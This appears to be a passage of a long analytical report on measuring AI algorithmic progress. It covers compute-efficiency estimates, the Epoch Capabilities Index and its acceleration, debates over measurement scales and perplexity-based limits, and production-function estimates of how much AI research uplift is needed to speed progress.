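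The most recent test is *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026). Patel and Han took one published training recipe and one public dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models with different combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP each. They compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, the newest dataset made training 12 times as compute-efficient as the oldest, and the newest recipe made it 3.7 times as efficient. Changing both improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year (1.49 to 1.65), or about 15-fold over the six years, which is again far below the product of the separate gains, about 44.

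Retraining separates the effect of a method from the effect of the laboratory that used it. But it is expensive, so researchers outside the companies do it with small models. A training run of 10^19 FLOP uses less than a millionth of the compute that a frontier model takes. The NanoGPT speedrun provides similar evidence and has thorough records, but Gundlach points out in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that it also misses effects that depend on scale.

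### Fitting scaling laws to published models

Researchers can avoid the cost of retraining by using models that other people have already trained. A language model's loss falls in a regular way as the model and its dataset grow, a relationship called a scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain in an infinitely large model trained on infinite data. Researchers estimate the other four numbers from the data. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*.

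*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) added the publication date to this formula. The study treated later models as if they had more parameters and data than they did, and estimated how fast this difference grew. Across 231 models from 2012 to 2023, the computation needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. With updated data, the central estimate is still about a threefold reduction a year, but the interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

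The method assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this can distort the result. If the laboratory with the best algorithms can train a leading model on a modest dataset, while a weaker rival needs a huge one to keep up, extra data seem to help very little in the published record. The estimate of algorithmic progress is then too high, because it includes gains over time that came from data. If the best laboratories also have the largest datasets, the estimate is too low.

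In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated as 93% or 16.5%, depending on the direction of this correlation. Controlled experiments suggest that the real error could be larger. In those experiments *β*, which measures how much extra data help, was about 0.37, but the fit to published models gave about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is the effect of time divided by *β*, so the rate could be nine times too high. A halving time of eight months would then become six years, or growth of about 12% a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, because the studies differ in many other ways that could explain the gap in *β*.

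### Benchmark scores and estimates of compute

Other studies use benchmark scores instead of loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. Together with estimates of training compute, the scale can be used to estimate how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Anson Ho, who worked on both this study and the scaling-law one, lists three results from the project in his Epoch AI guide, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The compute needed falls by a factor of six a year according to the main method, ten according to direct observation, and 20 according to an alternative regression.

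*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports even faster progress. It tracks the models that reached each capability level with the least training compute so far, and finds that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. One reader on LessWrong replied that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drove the result because their developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

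A hypothetical example shows why such models matter. Suppose the first model to reach a certain score uses 10^26 FLOP, though the best methods of the day would have needed only 2 × 10^25. A year later, another model reaches the same score with 5 × 10^24. Catch-up progress is 20-fold, but the best methods have improved only fourfold. Comparing a single pair of models can also give absurd results. About a month after Grok 4's release, GPT-5 matched it with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the gain would be 5^12, or about 240 million-fold.

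Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the progress that developers share from the differences between them. They related the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to training compute, release period and developer. Shared progress raised compute efficiency 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. But some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others, and even within a company, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. These differences are so large that the choice of models can affect an estimate of progress more than a year of real progress does.

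| Source | Models and period | Efficiency growth per year | Reported range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | – |
| Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* | Image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Language models, 2012–2023 | About 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023, extrapolated to large scale | 2.1-fold | – |
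| Mertens and colleagues | Language models, 2022–2025 | About 3.5-fold | – |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, three methods | 6-, 10- or 20-fold | 2 to 400 |
| MIRI | Language models, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Patel and Han | Small language models, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold | 1.49 to 1.65 |

These estimates do not form a time series. The newest is the lowest because it covers only public methods on small models. Its narrow range accounts for noise in the experiment but not for doubt about whether the result applies to frontier models. Epoch AI's guide gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold, and includes training after the initial phase. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

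The result also depends on what counts as equal performance. When Mertens and colleagues used a mathematics benchmark, shared progress rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary models with diffusion language models, which fill in missing words instead of writing from left to right. The diffusion models needed 17.8 times as much compute under one way of calculating loss and 12.8 times as much under another.

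### Gains that grow with scale

A single efficiency number makes sense only if a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes, the proportion that transformers saved grew with scale. Chan and colleagues quote figures showing that transformers were 6.3 times as efficient as LSTMs at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. A revised analysis gives 7.9 and 29.

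The saving grows because the transformer's loss falls more steeply as compute increases. Leave out the part of the loss that no model can remove, and suppose that the rest falls in proportion to 1/C^a for the old method and 1/C^b for the new one. Finding the amounts of compute that give equal loss leads to:

multiplier = k × C^(b/a − 1)

Here *C* is the new method's compute and *k* is a constant. If the slopes *a* and *b* are equal, the exponent is zero and the multiplier is the same at every scale. In the quoted figures, compute rises 30-fold and the multiplier rises 4.1-fold, so the exponent is about 0.42.

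Ho (2024), in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, asks whether researchers should scale up an old method until it matches a new one, or scale down the new method until it matches the old. Both comparisons give the same answer if the two methods' scaling curves have the same slope, but they give different answers for LSTMs and transformers. An LSTM would need 26 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 3 × 10^16 FLOP. A transformer would need about a tenth as much compute to match an LSTM trained with 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

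Growth in compute can therefore look like algorithmic progress. Suppose the exponent of 0.42 holds at larger scales and a laboratory's training compute grows fivefold a year. The transformer's multiplier over the LSTM then about doubles each year (5^0.42 ≈ 2), even if nobody invents a new algorithm. If compute growth rises to tenfold a year, the multiplier grows about 2.6-fold a year. Someone tracking only the multiplier might wrongly conclude that algorithmic progress had sped up, perhaps because of AI.

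The choice of reference model can even determine whether there is any measured progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency grows about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but shows no growth relative to ordinary transformers because it is always about twice theirs.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that language models became 3,360 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023 at the scale of leading models. The move from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, contributes another factor of 3.7, and its benefit also grows with scale. The other changes they included together contribute a factor of only 2.6, or about 9% a year.

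These figures rest on a long extrapolation. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, while the 2023 estimate is for about 10^22, so a small error in the LSTM's slope would change the result a lot. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have done better at large scale. Still, scale dependence helps explain why measured progress can be so fast when designs change so little. Epoch AI notes in its guide that tenfold growth a year would imply a million-fold gain in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, two models with fairly similar designs.

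Scale dependence also makes useful ideas harder to find. A method that looks unremarkable in a small experiment may be very valuable in a large one, so agents that test thousands of ideas on small models could discard it.

### Running costs, chips and prices

Training efficiency is about how much computation it takes to make a model, and inference efficiency is about how much it takes to run one. The two can move in opposite directions. Early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gained roughly as much on some science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but each answer took more computation. A company can also make the opposite trade by training a small model for much longer than usual. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that using 10 to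 100 times as much training compute can cut the computation needed to run the model about tenfold.

Inference efficiency matters for automated research because it determines how much research AI systems can do on a given number of chips. Most public evidence about it comes from prices. The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score level. These falls also reflect cheaper chips, lower profit margins and companies training models for longer to make them cheap to run.

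Suppose the price of reaching a given score with a company's models falls tenfold in a year. If a dollar now buys 1.3 times as much computation, and the company halves what it charges for each unit of computation, those two changes account for a factor of 2.6. The remaining factor of about 3.8 could come from better methods, or from extra training compute used to make the model small.

Tadepalli gives half the weight to an estimate that removes hardware gains and uses only open-weight models, whose prices depend less on one company's margins. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, this estimate puts efficiency growth at 3.2-fold a year (90% confidence interval 1.5 to 6.8). Tadepalli divides the other half equally among three training estimates: the scaling-law result for language models, the image-recognition result, and the 9% a year that Gundlach and colleagues found for gains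 that do not depend on scale. The weighted average is about 2.5-fold a year. It is a reasonable compromise for a forecast, but it combines quantities that can diverge.

### Better data and stronger teachers

If the team in the earlier example adopts its filter for near-identical files, its next model will need less computation to reach the same score, and the multiplier will rise just as it would with a better optimiser. Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data accounts for most of what people call algorithmic progress, though he sees signs that new architectures, optimisers and reinforcement learning have begun to contribute more.

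Patel and Han measured a 12-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from recipes, which supports this view for small models. The balance could be different for large models. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit more from careful filtering because they have little capacity to spare. Much of the work on recipes also made large training runs possible, for instance by keeping them stable, and that benefit does not appear in a comparison of small runs. Most of Patel and Han's datasets are selected from the same web crawl, so better filtering must eventually run out of material.

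A model can also learn from the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, and took 3% as much compute to train. This is a multiplier of about 33 if the compute used to train BERT is excluded. A laboratory starting from nothing would have had to train both models, using 103% of BERT's compute.

Efficiency gains from distillation also may not increase effective compute. Normally, a method that reaches an old level of performance with a tenth of the compute should reach a higher level with the full amount. But a student model that learns by copying its teacher may not have this advantage when it needs to surpass the teacher. Estimates that include distilled models can therefore be right about how fast competitors catch up but overstate how fast the best models improve.

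Even without distillation, efficiency at a fixed level of capability does not show how high a level a laboratory can reach. Chan and colleagues give the example of a benchmark on which a score of 50% takes less compute every year while the best score stays at 75%. Real data show a similar contrast. The compute needed for a low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among major developers between early 2023 and early 2025, and nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to scale, as the training compute of the top models grew almost 5,000-fold.

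Their data end in March 2025 and miss most of the later progress from reinforcement learning. Other estimates have a similar gap, since companies publish little about how much compute they use after pretraining. Post-training efficiency may be improving faster or slower than pretraining efficiency, and it now matters at least as much.

### Signs that AI is the cause

Chan and colleagues expect large and sustained increases in compute efficiency if AI speeds up research. Public estimates are too uncertain to detect even a doubling of the pace, which would raise growth from 2.8-fold to 8-fold a year and halve the compute needed every four months. Both rates lie well within the updated range of 1.5 to 64. Most estimates for recent years are higher than the estimate of threefold a year for 2012 to 2023, which could be a sign of acceleration. But they use different methods and include some gains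 from after pretraining, so the comparison is weak evidence that progress has sped up and even weaker evidence about AI's role.

Stronger evidence would come from a laboratory that measured its progress against the same baseline recipe at the same scale for several years. Suppose its efficiency at 10^22 FLOP doubled every year until researchers began to rely on agents, then quadrupled every year. AI would be a plausible cause if research staff and experiment compute had kept growing at the same rate. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) notes that attributing such gains also requires estimates of human research and training compute. Staff growth alone could have a large effect, since OpenAI's headcount has grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022, according to figures cited by Tadepalli.

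The source of efficiency gains can help show whether AI caused them. One new architecture could cause a sudden jump, as the transformer did, whether or not AI helped to find it. Many moderate gains in work that agents do well would point more clearly to AI. Such gains might appear in data filtering, because agents can propose filters, train small models on the results and compare scores. Patel and Han credit the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt with observing that automated researchers could have tested many past improvements in data this way. If efficiency rose equally fast in work that agents hardly touched, a cause other than AI would be more likely.

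| What a laboratory could disclose | Alternative explanation it would test |
|---|---|
| Multipliers against a fixed old recipe at several fixed amounts of compute | Larger training runs |
| Scores on unpublished tests | Training aimed at known benchmarks |
| Results with and without new data and teacher models | Purchased data or distillation |
| Growth of research staff and experiment compute | More people and chips |
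| Separate figures for training and inference | Savings in one at the expense of the other |
| Who or what proposed the largest improvements | Human ideas that arrived at the same time |

Some of these measurements would require a laboratory to train models it does not intend to release. Chan and colleagues suggest reducing the cost by using existing training runs or focusing on improvements made after pretraining. They consider the sensitivity of the results low to moderate, though a laboratory that has fallen behind would be reluctant to publish them. An industry-wide total would not show whether efficiency rose fastest at the companies that use AI most.

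Better data on efficiency progress would especially help forecasting. In Tadepalli's model of whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no additional chips or researchers, knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, compared with 24% for knowing all the other inputs together.

A laboratory could also test AI's effect directly by giving a new internal model to randomly chosen research teams a few months before the others, then comparing the multipliers each group finds. Good ideas would spread between the teams, so the comparison would probably understate the effect. It would still avoid the problem Whitfill identified in studies of published models, because early access would not depend on which teams were already ahead.

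## Capability indices: progress as a single slope

A capability index gives each model one score based on many benchmarks. The score reflects both better compute efficiency and larger training runs. An index can track progress over more years than any single benchmark because harder tests still distinguish between models after older ones saturate. Epoch AI's *Overview* introduces the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks.

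### One scale from many benchmarks

A plain average of scores would not work, because old models mostly have results on easy benchmarks and new ones on hard benchmarks. The ECI uses item response theory, a method that test designers developed to compare students who sat different exams. It assumes that each model has one ability, and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a steepness:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

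Here *C* is the model's ability (its ECI), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is its steepness. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a steep benchmark, a small difference in ability changes the score a lot. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, the puzzle test ARC-AGI and the machine-learning test WeirdML. A model needs about 13 more points of ability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but about 35 on WeirdML, which is less steep.

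Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130 and a steepness of 0.1, and a hard one has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2. Three hypothetical models are each tested on one or both.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not tested | 130 |
| B | 73% | 12% | 140 |
| C | Not tested | 73% | 155 |

Solving the formula for ability gives *C* = *D* + ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))/*α*, where *p* is the score. For model B, the easy benchmark gives 130 + 1/0.1 = 140, and the hard one gives 150 − 2/0.2 = 140. Models A and C have no benchmark in common, but B has scores on both benchmarks, which puts A and C on the same scale.

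The difficulties aren't known in advance, so Epoch AI estimates them together with the abilities, using far more than three models. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near 0% or 100% barely distinguish one ability from another. Each ECI has a margin of error. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in the September 2026 data, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, so its lead of 0.8 points over GPT-5.5 Pro is weak evidence that it is more capable.

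The scale's unit is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If it had put them 40 points apart instead of 20, every slope would double. Epoch AI therefore advises readers in its *FAQ* to ignore the absolute slope and look at how it changes. The ratio of the current slope to an earlier one, which measures acceleration, is the same in any unit.

### A twofold rise in 2024

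Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 set a new record. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the records and tried 5,000 dates for the point where they meet. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a ratio of 1.85. The 90% interval for the ratio is 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date is March 2023 to August 2024.

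In September 2026, Epoch AI split the records by type of model instead of by date. Reasoning models had advanced by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. Other models had advanced by 6 points a year. The faster rate is again about twice the slower one, but a different choice of models could give a very different ratio.

In the first dataset, GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 125.8, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Straight lines between those three models have slopes of 3.3 and 17.7 points a year, a fivefold acceleration. Starting a year earlier, with GPT-3.5 at 118.6, lowers the ratio to 3.5. Fitting lines to all the records avoids relying on three models, but seventeen records is still a small sample.

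A single company's slope can also overstate how fast the best available models are improving. Between Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic's score rose at 25 points a year. The best score from any company rose at about 15 points a year over almost the same weeks, so part of Anthropic's gain was catching up.

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* discusses a similar puzzle about the next model, Claude Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's internal index, whose slope has risen about 1.9-fold, Mythos represented roughly six months of progress in two months. Outside analysts who converted Mythos's score to Epoch AI's scale found it about on trend. Todd suspected that Anthropic's index contains more coding tasks for agents. A reader replied that both charts used Anthropic's scores and the converted one only added OpenAI and Google models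 for comparison.

The choice of benchmarks also matters, because one number summarises several skills. If Epoch AI added many hard coding tests, models especially good at coding would rise above the old trend partly because coding counted for more. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single ability with four. It followed an attempt to put people on the same scale as AI models, which was difficult because some benchmarks are trivial for humans but hard for AI.

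### Three measures with a break and one without

To find out whether the acceleration appeared only in the ECI, Epoch AI examined four measures in April 2026: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index made from WeirdML V2. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a specific date. It then tested how well each curve predicted the next six months of data when fitted only to earlier data.

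The ECI, time horizons and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. The best predictions generally came from fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models had made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so it is unclear from the data whether progress sped up suddenly or gradually.

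A single straight line fitted the WeirdML V2 data best. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Progress in programming and mathematics may have accelerated first because their answers are easy to check. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed a change in slope.

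The 2024 acceleration is also poor evidence that AI was speeding up research. It came before agents did much of the work, and it coincided with heavier reinforcement learning and more computation per answer. If agents had since sped up progress substantially, the slope should have risen again, but the public index shows no second acceleration through August 2026. The record rose by 14.8 points a year between o1-mini in September 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. No model in the data had beaten Fable 5 by mid-August, which left the record two points below the trend line but within the predicted range. AI may still have helped by offsetting the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

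OpenAI's November report includes the company's own version of the index, OpenAI ECI, as a measure of research output. It measures output better than the number of experiments or lines of code, because it rises only if models do better on tests. A company can score models before it releases them, so an internal index could show a change of pace months before a public one. Outsiders still need to compare changes in slope rather than points. If OpenAI's index rose by 20 points a year and Epoch AI's by 14, the difference could come entirely from how each index is scaled.

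### The scale objection

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that anyone can measure the speed of AI progress at all. The argument has four steps:

1. To say that progress is accelerating or stalling is to compare the sizes of successive gains.
2. Comparing sizes requires an interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same gain, as one more degree Celsius always means the same rise in temperature.
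3. Measures of AI capability show fairly reliably which model is better, but not by how much.
4. The measures therefore can't show whether capability is accelerating.

Lewis gives the analogy of a maths test on which one person scores 6 out of 10 and another scores 4. The first is probably better at maths, but it doesn't follow that they are 50% better. A rough link between test scores and mathematical ability is enough to rank people, but comparing the sizes of the gaps between them requires an almost exact link.

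Epoch AI regards its scale as linear, so that a rise from 100 to 110 is in theory as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis replies that this equality comes from assuming a logistic curve. On any one benchmark, for example, the formula treats a rise from 50% to 73% as the same gain in ability as a rise from 73% to 88%. Ho and colleagues tried a clipped straight line instead, and it fitted the scores about equally well. Lewis thinks the choice between such curves has little effect on the overall trend. The more serious assumption is that every benchmark, from chess puzzles to coding, has a curve of the same shape. Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models.

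Whether progress looks steady or accelerating can depend on the scale. Three hypothetical models come out a year apart with ECIs of 130, 140 and 150. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, so their horizons might be 1, 4 and 16 hours. The ECI rises by a steady 10 points a year, while the time horizon grows by 3 hours in the first year and 12 in the second.

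Treating hours as units of capability also has an odd consequence. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was more than twice as long as Opus 4.5's. Lewis notes that, measured in hours, this one update was therefore a larger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

#### New tests for new models

Lewis also offers an explanation of the 2024 break that involves no acceleration. Benchmarks released since then are about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones, and many test the mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning that reasoning models do well. METR's task set similarly shifts from very short tasks to longer ones from HCAST, and scores begin to climb faster at about that point. If the newer tests separate models more finely, steady improvement could look like acceleration on both measures, while WeirdML, a single benchmark that is not very steep, would show no break.

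This fits the pattern, but Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. The formula includes a steepness term to keep steeper benchmarks from distorting the ability estimates, and that term may have worked. One check would be to score each model only on benchmarks older than the model. If the break remained, new benchmarks could not have caused it, but if it disappeared, the reason might be that too few scores were left.

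The general objection about scales is also weaker against a sudden break than against a gradual acceleration. Suppose true capability is some unknown smooth function *f* of the ECI, always rising with it. The speed of true progress is then:

speed = f′(C) × (change in C per year)

*C* is the same immediately before and after a sudden break, so *f′(C)* is also the same and cancels out of the ratio. If the ECI's slope suddenly doubles, the rate of true progress doubles too, whatever the right scale is, unless that scale has a kink at the level models had reached in 2024. A switch to different tests could produce such a kink. The dispute about 2024 therefore depends on the benchmarks and on whether the break was sudden. Nobody can be sure that it was, because Epoch AI's interval for the date is 17 months wide.

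#### Other units

In the discussion of Lewis's essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, one reader pointed out that temperature scales involve conventions too. Thermometers that work in different ways can agree at the freezing and boiling points of water and differ elsewhere. Scientists dealt with this by testing which measurements predicted useful results. This is a good reason to keep improving AI indices, but it gives little support to the current ones. Thermometers mostly differ by small amounts, whereas the ECI and hours differ on whether progress is steady or exponential.

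Another reader thought the ECI and time horizons measure the same thing in different units, and Lewis largely agrees. The two charts become compatible if one compares the ECI with the logarithm of the horizon, as Epoch AI did. Three of Epoch AI's four measures show a break, which is still some evidence that the break is not a quirk of one index. The evidence would be stronger if the measures did not share the shift towards reasoning tests. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* expresses similar doubt that combining many benchmarks cancels out their distortions.

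Hours and FLOP at least have a true zero and equal units. As Lewis points out, a tenfold rise in effective compute need not make a model ten times as capable, but a claim about research speed does not depend on that. If efficiency at a fixed scale once doubled every year and now quadruples every year, researchers are cutting the computation for a given result twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. This comparison does not measure how impressive the results are. It seems the best answer to Lewis for judging whether AI accelerates AI research, though public estimates of efficiency are too uncertain to make much use of it.

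Lewis considers economic measures the least bad for the public's broader questions, because money is meaningful in itself. But they also have problems. A reader observed that if Anthropic's revenue trend continued, its revenue would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

### Perplexity as a shared limit

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Given a text it has not seen, the model assigns a probability *p* to each token that actually comes next. The loss *L* is the average of −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e*^*L*. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, equivalent to a choice between two equally likely options.

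OpenAI measures loss on private code that it keeps out of training, and tests models before the later stages of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 by the time OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems. Perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1, and the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to 47%. The change looks small given how much more the later models can do, which is Lewis's complaint about loss as a scale.

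OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, makes the case for the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that most AI methods merely harness the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data, and that developers should therefore compare their progress on prediction and use it to set common safety standards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that on 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, called on laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards required before each step up.

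A limit can be set on a scale with unequal steps, so the scale objection hardly affects this proposal. But the measure still has to rank models correctly and mean the same thing at every company. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December that perplexity does neither. Each company tests on its own code, so a loss of 0.76 at one may correspond to a different number at another. An outside body could fix this by testing every model on the same secret text and measuring loss per character, since companies divide text into tokens differently.

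The ranking problem is harder to fix. In Kaplan's figures, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index. Epoch AI's scores for the two, 128.8 and 142.7, are nearly as far apart. That gap equals about a year of progress at the pace since 2024, and it arose entirely after the stage at which OpenAI measures perplexity. A chart of perplexity would therefore have left out much of the acceleration in the ECI.

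Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game. A company could stop pretraining just short of the limit and use the remaining compute for reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that this might be the more dangerous path, and suggests placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories. Perplexity therefore looks inadequate as the only limit on capability. It would be more useful alongside a capability index, because gains with lower perplexity point to better pretraining, while gains at the same perplexity must come from later training or more computation per answer.

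## From faster researchers to faster progress

Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about twelve times as fast, yet METR estimates that the company's models improve only about twice as fast as before. The two figures may be compatible, because research also needs compute for experiments, and part of AI progress comes from larger training runs rather than research. Forecasters use a research production function, a formula for how these inputs combine, to estimate how much AI progress speeds up when researchers work faster.

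### From labour to effective compute

A laboratory's effective compute is *A* × *C*, where *C* is its training compute and *A* is the product of all the compute multipliers it has gained. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add:

growth of effective compute = g_A + g_C

Here *g_A* and *g_C* are the yearly growth rates of *A* and *C* on a logarithmic scale. Researchers affect only *g_A*, and a simple formula for it is:

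g_A = θ × L^w × X^(1−w) / A^b

*L* is research labour, counted so that an uplift of 2 doubles it, and *X* is experiment compute. The weight *w*, between 0 and 1, is the importance of labour relative to experiment compute. The exponent *b* determines how quickly ideas get harder to find as *A* grows, and *θ* is a constant that fixes the units.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a laboratory with a serial uplift of 4. If labour and experiment compute have equal weight and experiment compute stays the same, the multipliers grow twice as fast (4^0.5 = 2). If the multipliers previously supplied half of all growth, overall progress is 1.5 times as fast (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 = 1.5).

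### Cotra's calculation

In November 2026, Cotra worked backwards from METR's estimate that progress had doubled to calculate the labour uplift AI would need to provide to cause that doubling.

Let *s* be the share of earlier growth that came from compute multipliers, and *G* the overall speed-up. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, the multipliers must grow *m* times as fast:

m = 1 + (G − 1)/s

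If each source supplied half of the old growth, doubling the total takes it from 0.5 + 0.5 to 1.5 + 0.5, so the multipliers must grow three times as fast. Cotra estimates about 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because she is unsure how large the speed-up is and how much of it AI caused.

The required labour uplift is *m*^(1/*w*), where *w* is the weight given to labour. Cotra weights labour and experiment compute equally, so *w* is one half and the uplift is *m* squared, or between 4 and 9.

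#### When the easy ideas run out

That uplift would double progress at first, but faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Before AI helped much, hiring and growth in compute made up for the increasing difficulty. Hiring hasn't sped up, so AI has to supply the extra labour. Cotra estimates that the uplift needed by now is perhaps 10.

The size of this correction depends on how strong the acceleration is and how long it has lasted. Suppose staff and experiment compute both used to double every year, and this was just enough to keep the multipliers growing steadily. Ideas must then have become twice as hard to find each year. A laboratory that finds them twice as fast gets through two years' worth in one, so the difficulty rises fourfold a year. With equal weights, labour times experiment compute must rise 16-fold a year. Hiring and new chips each supply a factor of two, so AI must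 supply the remaining factor of four. An initial uplift of 4 would have to reach 8 within six months to maintain the pace. If the multipliers grew three times as fast, the uplift would have to rise from 9 to 36 in six months. Cotra's figure of 10 is near the bottom of this range, and she calls it very uncertain.

#### Other weights

The uplift needed at the start is also sensitive to the assumptions. The table shows the uplift that would double overall progress if training compute grows fivefold a year, without correcting for ideas getting harder to find.

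| Labour's weight *w* | Efficiency grows 2.8-fold a year (*s* = 39%) | Fivefold (*s* = 50%) | Tenfold (*s* = 59%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 24 | 16 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 9 | 7 |
| 0.55 | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

A weight of 0.55 comes from a model by Ryan Greenblatt that Tadepalli also uses. It fits Kwa's guess that overall R&D will double in speed once researchers' uplift reaches about 3.5, since 3.5^0.55 is almost exactly 2. All the combinations in the table require an uplift of at least 4, so it is fairly safe to conclude that labour uplift must be much larger than the acceleration it causes, but the exact figure of 9 is much less certain.

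Cotra also assumes that experiment compute stayed on its old trend. If the laboratory had twice as much as the trend predicts, the uplift needed in the central case would fall from 9 to 4.5. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experiment compute speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 with no help from AI. A laboratory whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more experiment compute, because each researcher can make better use of it.

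Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, uses the same model to estimate how much compute a given uplift would be worth. With an uplift of 7, a laboratory should prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute to losing its AI, because 7^0.55 × 0.09^0.45 is about 1. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would accept such a trade. OpenAI asked its own researchers how much of their team's compute they would give up to use frontier models instead of GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 30%. In Greenblatt's model, this corresponds to an uplift of only about 1.3. That figure leaves out whatever researchers had already gained from GPT-5.2, but it is still hard to reconcile with an uplift near 10 unless Anthropic's researchers gain far more from AI than OpenAI's do.

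### How far labour can replace compute

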